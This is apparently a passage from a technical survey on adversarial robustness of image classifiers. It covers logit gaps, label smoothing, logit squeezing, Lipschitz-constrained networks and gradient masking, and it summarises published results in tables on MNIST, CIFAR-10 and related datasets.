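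To find out which features of the logits matter, Seguin and colleagues used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the logits of a trained "teacher". A student that saw only clean images but copied a robust teacher reached 30.4% robust accuracy. They then altered the teacher's logits before training new students:

| Logits the student learned to copy | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
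|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher's logits, unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Highest logit kept in place, the rest shuffled among the other classes | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's wrong answers corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values, arranged in a standard network's order of classes | 87.9% | 0.0% |

All these changes only rearrange each image's ten logits among the classes, so the logit norm and the difference between the top two logits are the same in every row. Robust accuracy, however, ranges from 30.4% to zero. The teacher's answers were wrong for 19.6% of the training images, and correcting them removed nearly all the robustness that had survived the shuffling. Apparently those errors carried information about which classes resemble each other.

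Robust and standard networks also differ in which images they classify confidently. Seguin and colleagues ranked each class's test images by confidence. They found that 11.8% of images moved by more than half the ranking's length between a robust and a standard network, compared with about 1.1% between two robust networks. They concluded that simple penalties on logits are unlikely to produce robust networks.

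The experiment is limited because it tests the targets that students learn from, which a student need not match exactly. One result suggests that the size of the targets matters. A student trained on a teacher from epoch 20 reached nearly 40% robust accuracy, but one trained on a teacher from epoch 200 had none. Seguin and colleagues attribute this to the large gaps of late teachers on the training images. Small gaps may therefore be necessary for this kind of transfer, though they are not sufficient.

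### The case against small gaps

The opposite hypothesis is strongest when the gradients stay the same, because a smaller logit gap then always means that a smaller change to the input can cause an error. If the gradient gap stays at 200, for example, narrowing the logit gap from 4 to 1 cuts the distance to an error from 0.02 to 0.005.

In their 2022 paper, Kanai and colleagues looked for this effect in several variants of adversarial training that had done badly under AutoAttack. These variants concentrate on images close to the boundary between classes, on the theory that a network has limited capacity and should use it where errors are likely. GAIRAT gives more weight to images that PGD can push across the boundary in fewer steps, and MAIL to images whose true class has a small lead in probability. MMA tries to increase each image's distance to the boundary, MART puts extra emphasis on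 misclassified images, and EWAT adds weight to images with uncertain predictions.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The gap is an average over attacked training images, and a negative value means a wrong class is ahead on average.

| Training method | Average gap | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 3.66 | 52.5% | 48.0% |
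| MART | 3.46 | 54.0% | 46.9% |
| EWAT | 2.25 | 52.3% | 48.2% |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 62.0% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 55.0% | 39.6% |
| MMA | −0.56 | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The three methods with average gaps near or below zero scored 8 to 11 points lower than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, although GAIRAT seemed nearly 10 points better under PGD. Plain adversarial training split the training images into an easy group with large gaps and a difficult group with gaps near zero. With GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA, almost all images had gaps near zero. These methods had narrowed the gaps of easy images by giving them less weight, without widening the gaps of the difficult images that received more.

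Gap and robustness match only roughly. EWAT has a clearly smaller average gap than plain adversarial training but about the same accuracy under AutoAttack. In a larger CIFAR-10 network, MMA has an average gap of 2.73 and MAIL 0.20, yet both are about 43% accurate. The gaps also come from the end of training, whereas the accuracies come from the epoch with the highest accuracy under PGD.

Slope complicates the comparison further. The steepest logits of these variants were steeper than those of plain adversarial training, so the networks were more sensitive as well as having smaller gaps. Kanai and colleagues therefore also counted potentially misclassified images, meaning those whose gap is smaller than the budget times the sum of the slopes of the true logit and the steepest logit. Methods with more such images tended to have lower accuracy under AutoAttack. This is better evidence for the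 ratio of gap to slope than for the gap alone.

### A loss that widens the gaps

A more direct test is to widen the gaps and see whether robustness improves. In the same paper, Kanai and colleagues did this with the one-vs-the-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L_OVR = log(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ log(1 + exp(z_k)), summed over the wrong classes k

Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so it is close to zero once the true logit is far above the others. The one-vs-the-rest loss is close to zero only when the true logit is far above zero and every wrong logit is far below zero. It is never smaller than cross-entropy for the same logits.

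In the simplified problem where training moves the logits directly, the true logit eventually grows like log(wt), and each wrong logit falls at the same rate. The gap between them therefore grows like 2 log(wt), whereas under cross-entropy it grows like log(Kwt). The ratio of the two gaps approaches 2 regardless of the weights or the number of classes, so giving an image more weight in the cross-entropy loss cannot achieve the same result. In adversarial training on real images, the average gap was 1.56 to 1.87 times as large as with cross-entropy.

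Their full method, SOVR, uses the new loss for the images with the smallest gaps in each training batch and cross-entropy for the rest. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they applied the new loss to 40% of the images. Compared with plain adversarial training, the average gap rose from 3.66 to 4.34, the slopes changed little, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.0% to 49.4%. Accuracy under the same attack also rose from 45.6% to 48.5% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and from 59.3% to 60.9% on CIFAR-10 when training included a million synthetic images.

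Since the slopes hardly changed, this is the clearest evidence that wider gaps help. However, the gains are small, and wider gaps do not always improve robustness. Applying the new loss to more than 40% of the images widened the gaps on the training images further, but the networks overfitted and robust accuracy fell. On SVHN, EWAT had a larger average gap than SOVR (9.32 against 7.59) but a lower accuracy under AutoAttack (47.6% against 48.5%).

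SOVR is also a problem for the small-logit hypothesis, because its loss favours large logits. In the simplified ten-class problem, the L2 norm of the logits eventually becomes more than three times as large under the one-vs-the-rest loss as under cross-entropy.

### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

Béthune and colleagues study networks that by design have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the L2 norm. With two classes, such a network computes a single score f(x) and predicts the class from its sign. Since the score can change by at most 1 per unit of change in the image, no attack smaller than |f(x)| can change the prediction. This makes |f(x)| the certified distance, so a small score always means a weak guarantee.

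This limit also prevents the loss from approaching zero. Suppose two images with opposite labels are 1 apart. If their scores are equally far from zero, they can be at most 0.5 and −0.5. The cross-entropy loss on each image is then 0.47, even though the classifier labels both correctly. Béthune and colleagues show that the limit does not make the networks less expressive, because dividing any conventional network by its own Lipschitz constant makes it meet the limit without changing its predicted labels.

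The loss does need adjusting, and the usual way is to multiply the score by a number τ, called the temperature, before computing the loss:

L = −log σ(y · τ · f(x))

Here y is 1 or −1 according to the label, and σ is the two-class version of softmax. For the two images above, a temperature of 20 reduces the loss from 0.47 to 0.00005. The temperature also decides which images matter most in training. At high temperatures, images with comfortable scores contribute almost nothing, so training concentrates on images that are misclassified or close to the boundary. This favours accuracy. At very low temperatures, the loss is almost a straight line:

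L ≈ log 2 − y · τ · f(x) / 2

Training then rewards an increase in any image's score equally, even if the image is already safe. The resulting classifier has the largest possible average certified distance, with distances for misclassified images counted as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that such a classifier can be almost as inaccurate as guessing, even when the classes do not overlap. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, changing the temperature traded off clean accuracy against robust accuracy, and a small network with suitable settings reached 88.2% clean accuracy.

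Later work uses the same control for other tasks. *LipSSD* (2026) applies it to object detection and reports that higher temperatures improve accuracy but reduce robustness. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses it in networks that assign a class to every pixel. Other papers instead divide the logits by the temperature. Brau and colleagues explain that larger temperatures then improve certified accuracy at large distances and reduce clean accuracy. *LiST* (2026) avoids the choice by adjusting the Lipschitz constant, since dividing the logits by τ is the same as dividing the Lipschitz constant by τ.

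These networks show how both hypotheses can be true. Their output f(x) is multiplied by the temperature τ before softmax, so τ · f(x) acts as the logit gap. Suppose an image has a certified distance of 0.1 when the network is trained at a temperature of 20, and 0.3 when it is trained at a temperature of 1. The logit gaps are then 2 and 0.3, so the network with the smaller gap has the stronger guarantee. Within either network, however, images with larger gaps always have larger certified distances. The low temperature helps because it changes what the network learns, which rescaling the logits after training cannot do.

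### When the two hypotheses conflict

The two hypotheses are compatible if one compares networks and the other compares images within a network. Seguin and colleagues observed that a robust network can have smaller logits than a fragile one, while its most vulnerable images are those with the smallest logit gaps.

The two hypotheses also need not conflict when the norm falls but the gap does not. However, in a ten-class network, a gap of 4 requires an L2 norm of at least 3.8, so constraining the norm below 3.8 must narrow the gap.

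The two hypotheses conflict when a change in training narrows the logit gap on the same images whose robustness it is meant to improve. The small-logit hypothesis holds if the gradient gap falls by a larger factor than the logit gap, as it does in adversarial training. The opposite hypothesis holds if the gradient gap falls by a smaller factor or rises, as with GAIRAT and MAIL compared with plain adversarial training. If both gaps fall by the same factor, neither hypothesis holds.

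A penalty on logit size acts directly on the logit gap but not on the gradient gap, so whether it improves robustness depends on how the network's input gradients respond during training.

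## Logit squeezing and label smoothing

Logit squeezing and label smoothing keep a network's logits small without adversarial examples. Squeezing adds a logit-norm penalty to the training loss. Smoothing changes the labels so that very large logit gaps no longer lower the loss. Much of the evidence for both methods comes from networks also trained on noisy images.

Label smoothing, the older of the two methods, began as a way to stop classifiers from becoming overconfident. In 2016, David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow reported that it also gave a small amount of robustness. They used it as a less compute-intensive replacement for defensive distillation, in which a network learns from another network's softened probabilities.

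Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) arrived at logit squeezing through a control experiment in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They were studying a penalty on the difference between the logits of a clean image and its attacked version. For comparison, they tried *clean logit pairing*, which penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes. To their surprise, it gave 39.1% accuracy on SVHN under 10-step PGD with perturbations of up to 12/255, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training.

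They suspected that the pairing penalty worked by shrinking the logits, so they tried penalising the logit norm directly. The two penalties are closely related. On average, the squared difference between two randomly chosen logit vectors is twice their variance over the training set. Pairing therefore pulls logits towards their average over all images, while squeezing pulls them towards zero. On MNIST, squeezing gave 86.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3, against 93.2% for adversarial training. The squeezed networks were also trained on noisy images, but training with noise alone gave about 25%.

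More recent work mostly uses smoothed labels inside adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes several smoothed-label methods that improve adversarial training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds plain smoothing inadequate for images that are hard to learn and smooths their labels more.

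### What label smoothing does to the gap

Label smoothing with strength α, as Kanai and colleagues define it, gives the true class a target of 1 − α and each of the other K − 1 classes a target of α/(K − 1). For ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.9 for the true class and about 0.011 for each of the others.

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target, so at the minimum the probabilities equal the targets. Unlike one-hot labels, smoothed labels allow this with finite logits: the true class need only be (1 − α)(K − 1)/α times as probable as each wrong class. The best gap is the logarithm of that number:

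gap = log[ (1 − α)(K − 1) / α ]

In the ten-class example this is log 81, or about 4.4. It follows from Proposition 1 of Kanai and colleagues, which has the same assumptions as their theorem about infinite logits.

Larger gaps now cost something. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show this by rewriting the smoothed loss in terms of the gaps. With the definition of α above, and with M_m for the true logit minus the logit of wrong class m, their result becomes

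L = log( 1 + Σ exp(−M_m) ) + α · (average of the M_m)

where the sum and the average run over the wrong classes. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the second is a penalty on the average gap. If all nine gaps in the example are equal, the loss is 0.54 at a gap of 4.4 and about 1.0 at a gap of either 2 or 10.

Label smoothing therefore fixes the gaps between logits but not their norm. Kannan and colleagues point out that very large logits can satisfy smoothed labels as long as they give the right probabilities. A true-class logit of 104.4 with nine wrong-class logits of 100 has the same loss as 4.4 with nine zeros, although its L2 norm is about 318 instead of 4.4. This is why Proposition 1 guarantees finite logits only if at least one of them is finite to begin with.

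In practice the logit norm falls too. The slopes of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero across classes, so the loss does not push the average logit up or down, and the logits stay fairly close to zero. Fu and colleagues measured the approximate range of the logits at different smoothing strengths. The predicted gaps in the table assume ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, which they used in their main experiments.

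| α, as Fu and colleagues define it | Predicted gap | Measured range of logits | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.3 | 3.19 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

The widths are slightly larger than the predicted gaps, which makes sense because the widths cover many images. The theory of the optimum therefore describes real networks well, even though it leaves out the training process.

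The predicted gap for α = 0.1 is log 91 here instead of log 81 because Fu and colleagues, like Shafahi and colleagues, define α differently. They take a share α from the true class and divide it equally among all K classes, including the true one, which gives targets of 0.91 and 0.01 for ten classes. Their α can be converted to the first definition by multiplying it by (K − 1)/K, which is 0.9 for ten classes. The difference matters most when α is high. At α = 0.9, the first definition gives all ten classes the same target, so the labels carry no information, while the second gives the true class 0.19 and each of the others 0.09.

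### What squeezing does to the norm

Logit squeezing keeps the one-hot labels and adds the squared L2 norm of the logits to the loss on each image:

L + (λ/2) · ‖z‖₂²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the slopes to zero again gives the optimum, which is Proposition 2 of Kanai and colleagues:

- The true logit is z_t = (1 − p_t)/λ.
- Each wrong logit is z_m = −p_m/λ.

Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, no optimal logit can be further than 1/λ from zero. The optimal logits also sum to zero, so squeezing removes the shared offset that label smoothing leaves undetermined.

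The probabilities on the right-hand side of these equations depend on the logits, so the equations have to be solved numerically. For ten classes and λ = 0.1, the true logit is about 2.8 and each wrong logit about −0.3. The gap is about 3.1, the L2 norm about 3.0 and the confidence in the true class about 0.72. Smoothing with α = 0.28 would give the same probabilities. For a single training image, the two methods therefore produce the same gap when their strengths match.

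Shafahi and colleagues use a slightly different penalty, β times the unsquared norm of all the logits in a training batch, so their β is not comparable with λ. An unsquared norm also pulls on small logits as hard as on large ones, so a strong enough penalty can shrink the logits to zero. This may be why their training often failed at large β. In one set of MNIST networks, clean accuracy was 99.2% with β = 5 but 12.9% with β = 10.

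### From wide margins to tight clusters

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, work out what a logit penalty changes in a simpler case, a linear classifier with two classes. The classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of this score gives the class. Let z be the score with its sign arranged so that positive means correct. The loss on one example is

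(1 − α) · log(1 + exp(−z)) + α · f(z)

where f is a convex penalty that treats z and −z alike, such as z². Label smoothing is a special case.

Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as z grows. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent keeps making the weights larger while their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. With the penalty, the loss has its minimum at a finite target z*. For f(z) = z² and α = 0.1, the target is about 1.1, so training lowers a score of 5.

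A linear classifier usually cannot give every example a score of exactly z*, so training has to compromise. It does this in two ways:

- The direction of the weights determines how widely the scores spread relative to their mean, and training chooses the direction with the smallest ratio of spread to mean.
- The length of the weight vector then moves the mean close to z*.

Beck and colleagues prove this for Gaussian data, where a wider spread always raises the average loss if the mean is fixed. They also prove it for any data when the loss is quadratic, as it roughly is near the target. The resulting direction is Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the mean of the features and Σ is their covariance, both calculated after flipping the sign of one class. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, introduced in 1936.

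Because this direction depends only on the data, the form and strength of the penalty should have little effect on accuracy. Beck and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier on fixed features from a trained ResNet-18. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose sharply when they introduced a penalty, then levelled off as they strengthened it. In an idealised model where the useful feature has no noise, the penalty also halves the number of training examples needed for perfect accuracy on new data. With more than two classes, the logits of each class cluster around their own target, which has one high value and equal low values, as in the ten-class examples above.

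This theory concerns generalisation to new clean data, not adversarial attacks, and covers only linear classifiers, whose features do not change during training. If anything, its implication for robustness is unfavourable. The maximum-margin boundary of a linear classifier has, by definition, the greatest L2 distance to the nearest training example, so a penalty that turns the boundary in another direction must reduce this distance.

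### Robustness from smoothing alone

*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019) provided the best early evidence that label smoothing alone could improve robustness. Summers and Dinneen trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a perturbation budget of 0.03. They trained the smoothed network only on clean images.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
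|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Label smoothing | 86.9% | 54.7% | 41.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 50.5% | 46.1% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |

Under 10-step PGD, label smoothing came within five percentage points of adversarial training, with far higher clean accuracy and a small fraction of the computation. Even very weak smoothing, which gave the wrong classes a total share of just 0.01, raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%. Accuracy under PGD improved only gradually as the smoothing became stronger.

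With 0.75 of the target probability assigned to the wrong classes, the range of the logits fell from about 20 to about 1.2, close to the theoretical optimal gap of log 3, or about 1.1. The logits also formed two distinct groups, one for true classes and one for wrong ones. Summers and Dinneen thought that this consistency might contribute to robustness.

The right-hand side of the table is much less favourable. Running PGD for longer removed most of the smoothed network's apparent robustness but almost none of the adversarially trained network's. SPSA, which does not use the model's gradients, gave a similar result on a sample of 1,000 images. Summers and Dinneen concluded that smoothing provides mild robustness in the worst case but makes adversarial examples much harder to find, though they could not explain how.

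The effect also depended heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, smoothing left 0.9% accuracy under 10-step PGD, compared with 23.9% for adversarial training. On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, the figures were 4.4% and 39.6%. These results suggest that the link between small logits and robustness is not general.

Other researchers obtained similar results with weak attacks. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) reports gains on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN against FGSM and three other gradient-based attacks. Fu and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network with α = 0.9 and measured 74.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, higher than either of the two adversarially trained networks they compared it with. An attack that restarted from 20 deliberately varied starting points reduced this to 0.15%, but left the adversarially trained networks at 49.1% and 52.7%.

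Evidence is mixed on whether smoothed networks resist attacks built on other models. Summers and Dinneen built adversarial examples on five differently trained networks and tested them on a smoothed network, which classified at least 66.7% of each set correctly. Against examples from a second smoothed network, its accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 60.8% when the number of attack steps rose from 10 to 1,000. Fu and colleagues, however, found that their smoothed network could not resist attacks built on a network with standard training. The two studies used different architectures, which might explain the disagreement.

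### Why noise matters

Shafahi and colleagues combined squeezing and smoothing with Gaussian noise. They added a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value of the training images, but not the test images. The table shows the accuracy of MNIST networks under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3. All except the adversarially trained network were trained for 400,000 iterations. The table uses Shafahi and colleagues' definition of α.

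| Training | Noise (σ) | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.5 | 99.09% | 11.24% |
| Squeezing, β = 2 | 0 | 64.14% | 0.00% |
| Squeezing, β = 2 | 0.3 | 97.17% | 76.08% |
| Squeezing, β = 2 | 0.5 | 99.21% | 79.13% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0 | 99.36% | 0.00% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.39% | 15.59% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.3 | 99.40% | 70.97% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.5 | 99.20% | 76.81% |
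| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.7 | 99.04% | 66.34% |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 98.8% | 93.20% |

Neither noise nor a logit constraint achieved much alone, but together they reached nearly 80%. Longer training also helped, taking a network with α = 0.95 and σ = 0.3 from 60.7% after 100,000 iterations to 83.6% after two million.

Shafahi and colleagues explain the combination with the ratio of logit gap to gradient gap:

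- Noise alone widens the logit gap and slightly reduces the gradient gap, so robustness rises a little.
- Smoothing alone reduces the gradient gap, but the logit gap collapses and cancels the benefit. Robustness falls slightly.
- Smoothing with noise reduces the gradient gap dramatically, by making the slopes both smaller and more alike. The ratio rises sharply.

Logit squeezing with noise also makes the slopes smaller, but it does not align them. Unexpectedly, it increases the logit gap, whereas label smoothing does not. A norm penalty can therefore occur alongside a wider gap, but only when noise is added.

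Their explanation for the smaller slopes is that a logit constraint acts only on images the network sees in training. The network can behave differently on attacked images, which are close to natural images but not identical to them. Training on noisy images extends the constraint to the region around natural images. More noise extends it further but weakens the combined effect on the slopes. In their experiments, low noise worked better against FGSM and higher noise against attacks with many steps.

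With one-hot labels, a network can cope with noise by widening the gaps between its logits until the noise no longer changes the answer. Label smoothing and logit squeezing prevent this by giving the logits a finite target, so that gaps that are too wide raise the loss. Noisy copies of an image then have a low loss only if their logits are also near the target, so the logits must change little when noise changes the pixels.

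Random noise is nevertheless a poor substitute for an attacker. Let g be the difference between the gradients of two logits. If the logits are roughly linear, noise changes the gap between them by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ‖g‖₂, because the effects of the pixel changes mostly cancel out. An attacker can choose the direction of each pixel change so that the effects add up, which shifts the gap by ε‖g‖₁. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, ‖g‖₁ can be up to 28 times ‖g‖₂. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the attacker's effect can therefore be about 17 times as large as that of typical noise, even though ε is smaller than σ. Training on noise can make the slopes smaller, but it does not guarantee that they are small enough to resist an attack.

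On MNIST, smoothing or squeezing with noise also left about 400 of the 1,024 neurons in the layer before the logits effectively inactive, as adversarial training did. With standard training, every neuron responded to at least some images.

### The claim to match adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues reported better results than adversarial training. They used a wide ResNet, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and noise with a standard deviation of 30 on the 0–255 scale. Training took 160,000 iterations, while adversarial training with seven PGD steps took as much computation as 640,000 of these iterations.

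| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD on the loss | 20-step PGD on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, β = 10, with noise | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, with noise | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

The smoothed network's targets were only 0.145 for the true class and 0.095 for each wrong one, which gives an optimal logit gap of 0.42, yet its clean accuracy was above 90%. Its robust accuracy fell by 13 points when PGD targeted the logits instead of the loss, which put it below the adversarially trained network. The squeezed network was more accurate than the adversarially trained one under both versions of the attack.

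Against adversarial examples from another model, the best smoothed network reached about 73% accuracy, compared with 64% for adversarial training. However, Shafahi and colleagues took the 64% figure from the paper by Mądry and colleagues and did not measure it with the same attacks.

They then tested whether the squeezed network's advantage would survive stronger attacks. Nine restarts of PGD on the loss lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86%. More steps of PGD on the logits had a larger effect:

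| PGD steps | Accuracy of the squeezed network |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
| 40 | 45.33% |
| 100 | 42.36% |
| 400 | 41.58% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

A 40-step attack already reduced accuracy below the 46.90% that the adversarially trained network had kept against 20 steps. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that their network was less robust against such long attacks, but they called the decline slight and noted that their network had better clean accuracy and needed less computation to train. They did not combine the longest attacks with many restarts.

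Their other checks were weaker. They gave PGD an unlimited budget and confirmed that accuracy fell to zero, which shows that the attack works to some extent. But any network, however robust, must fail once the budget exceeds half the pixel range. At a budget of 50/255, about six times the usual one, 30-step PGD still left 14.5% of images correctly classified. They also plotted the loss around eight test images and saw no sign of the irregular surface that can trap a gradient-based attack, but eight images are a small sample.

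More worryingly, one of their smoothed CIFAR-10 networks, with α = 0.9, classified 33.9% of images correctly under 20-step PGD but only 2.0% under FGSM at the same budget. If both figures are right, PGD failed on almost a third of the images for which FGSM, a much simpler attack, found adversarial examples. Otherwise, there was an error in the test.

On CIFAR-100, a squeezed network trained with noise reached 30.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 17.1% for an adversarially trained network. The comparison favoured squeezing, because the adversarially trained network had trained on attacks of only two steps. When the attack was lengthened from 7 to 200 steps, the squeezed network's accuracy fell 11 points, from 37.1% to 26.0%, while the adversarially trained network's fell less than four.

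Attacks with hundreds of steps therefore hurt the networks with constrained logits much more than the adversarially trained ones, both in this test and in Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 test. But adding steps does not always make an attack stronger. When Fu and colleagues went from 10 steps to 40 and made each step smaller, the measured accuracy of their smoothed network rose from 64% to 73%. Step size and restarts also matter. With more steps, larger steps and thousands of restarts, Mosbach and colleagues cut accuracy from 70.6% to 5.0% on an MNIST network trained with squeezing and noise.

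## Gradient masking and tests with stronger attacks

The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, with no change to the network, because the stronger attack found adversarial examples that the weaker one had missed. Very large logits can cause this kind of gradient masking by reducing the gradient to exactly zero, and very small logits can cause it by pointing the gradient in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

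### The gradient that PGD follows

For an image of true class y, Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels as

∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_k ∇z_k, summed over the wrong classes k

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so the first term splits into one piece for each wrong class:

∇L = Σ p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y)

Each bracketed term is a direction in which one wrong class gains on the true class, and p_k is its weight. Rescaling the logits changes these weights.

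Small gradients alone do not stop PGD, because it uses only their signs. If a defence divided every gradient by a million, PGD would take the same steps. With two classes, the sum that makes up the gradient has a single term, so rescaling the logits cannot change the gradient's direction. A defence can disrupt PGD's steps only by making the gradient exactly zero or changing its signs.

### Large logits and vanishing gradients

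When the true class is far ahead, the probability of each wrong class is roughly exp(−gap). Computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers, which have limited precision. Once the gap exceeds about 17, p_y rounds to exactly 1, and the true class's slope drops out of the gradient. Once it exceeds about 104, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero. The whole gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

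Multiplying the cat example's logits by 200 is enough to mask the gradient. The logits become 400, 200 and 0, so the largest two differ by 200. Every adversarial example for the original classifier still works on the scaled one, but PGD doesn't move the input from its starting point.

Croce and Hein credit this observation to a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who broke defensive distillation. That defence divides the logits by a high temperature during training but not afterwards, which leaves the trained network with much larger logits.

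Croce and Hein divided the logits of a defended CIFAR-10 network by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 iterations of PGD at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a large enough number made the same attack far more successful.

The same rounding hides information in the network's output. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) made 1,000 adversarial examples for a ResNet-50 and continued each attack for 100 steps. The network's confidence in the wrong class reached 100% after a few steps and stayed there, while the highest logit kept rising.

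Logit regularisation prevents this problem because a logit gap of 3 or 4 is far too small to reach the limits of 32-bit precision, so in this one respect the network is easier to test.

### Small logits and averaged directions

Small logits have the opposite effect on the weights. If the logits of the wrong classes are nearly equal, so are their probabilities, and the gradient points towards an average of all the wrong classes, even though the attacker needs to raise only one of them above the true class.

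Suppose a ten-class network gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 10 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. "Dog" then has 95% of the total weight in the gradient. If we divide all the logits by 10, its share falls to 17%.

This can reverse the direction in which PGD moves a pixel. Suppose raising one pixel value makes "dog" gain on "cat" at a rate of 1 and makes each of the other eight classes lose ground to "cat" at a rate of 0.5. With the original logits, the weighted sum of these rates is 0.92, so PGD raises the pixel value. With the smaller logits, the sum is −0.24, so PGD lowers the value, which moves the image away from the nearest error.

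An attacker can avoid this with the margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner used:

L = −z_y + (highest logit among the wrong classes)

The gradient of this loss involves only the true class and the wrong class with the largest logit, so the other classes cannot dilute it. If averaging across classes were the main reason attacks fail on smoothed networks, switching to this loss should sharply reduce the networks' measured accuracy.

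The evidence is mixed. Shafahi and colleagues found that a smoothed CIFAR-10 network lost 13 points of accuracy when PGD targeted the logits instead of the cross-entropy loss, which fits the explanation. But when Fu and colleagues made the same kind of switch on their own smoothed network, its accuracy fell only from 74.83% to 74.10%, so something else must have stopped PGD there.

### Uneven loss surfaces

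To find the obstacle, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around test images, using a plane spanned by two random directions in pixel space for each image. For networks trained with squeezing or clean logit pairing, the surface could contain many local maxima, points where every short step lowers the loss. PGD climbs the nearest peak and stays there, even if the image is still correctly classified at that point and a higher peak lies elsewhere within the budget.

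Such plots can suggest gradient masking but can't prove it. One MNIST network trained with adversarial logit pairing had a local maximum at the clean image, yet it withstood even the strongest attack well. A plot that shows no peaks doesn't rule out masking either, because a plane through a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions can easily miss the peaks that trap an attack.

A more direct check is to restart PGD many times on one image and record the final losses. Mosbach and colleagues used 10,000 restarts per image on an MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing. A loss above −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, guarantees an error, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher one. For some images, only a few of the restarts reached a loss this high.

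An attack may need many restarts when few starting points lead to an adversarial example. If one start in a thousand does, a single run has a 0.1% chance of finding one, 20 runs have about a 2% chance, and 10,000 runs are almost certain to succeed.

### Squeezing and clean pairing under stronger PGD

Kannan and colleagues had not released their squeezed or clean-paired networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, again with noisy images. They searched over the attack's step sizes and iteration counts instead of using the defaults, and tested each network on 1,000 images. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Default" is PGD with the usual small steps, "larger steps" also uses more iterations, and "restarts" repeats that stronger attack from many starting points.

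| Dataset and training | Clean | SPSA | Default | Larger steps | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing | 98.8 | 54.1 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, clean pairing | 98.8 | 44.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.9 | 92.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 81.7 | 13.6 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, clean pairing | 73.9 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 65.7 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
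| Tiny ImageNet, squeezing | 49.4 | – | 12.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean pairing | 48.5 | – | 12.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 41.2 | – | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the default attack took 40 steps of 0.01. The stronger attack took 200 steps of about 0.2, and the last column adds 10,000 restarts. The larger steps and the restarts each lowered the squeezed network's accuracy by more than 30 points, while the adversarially trained network lost only about seven points of accuracy in total.

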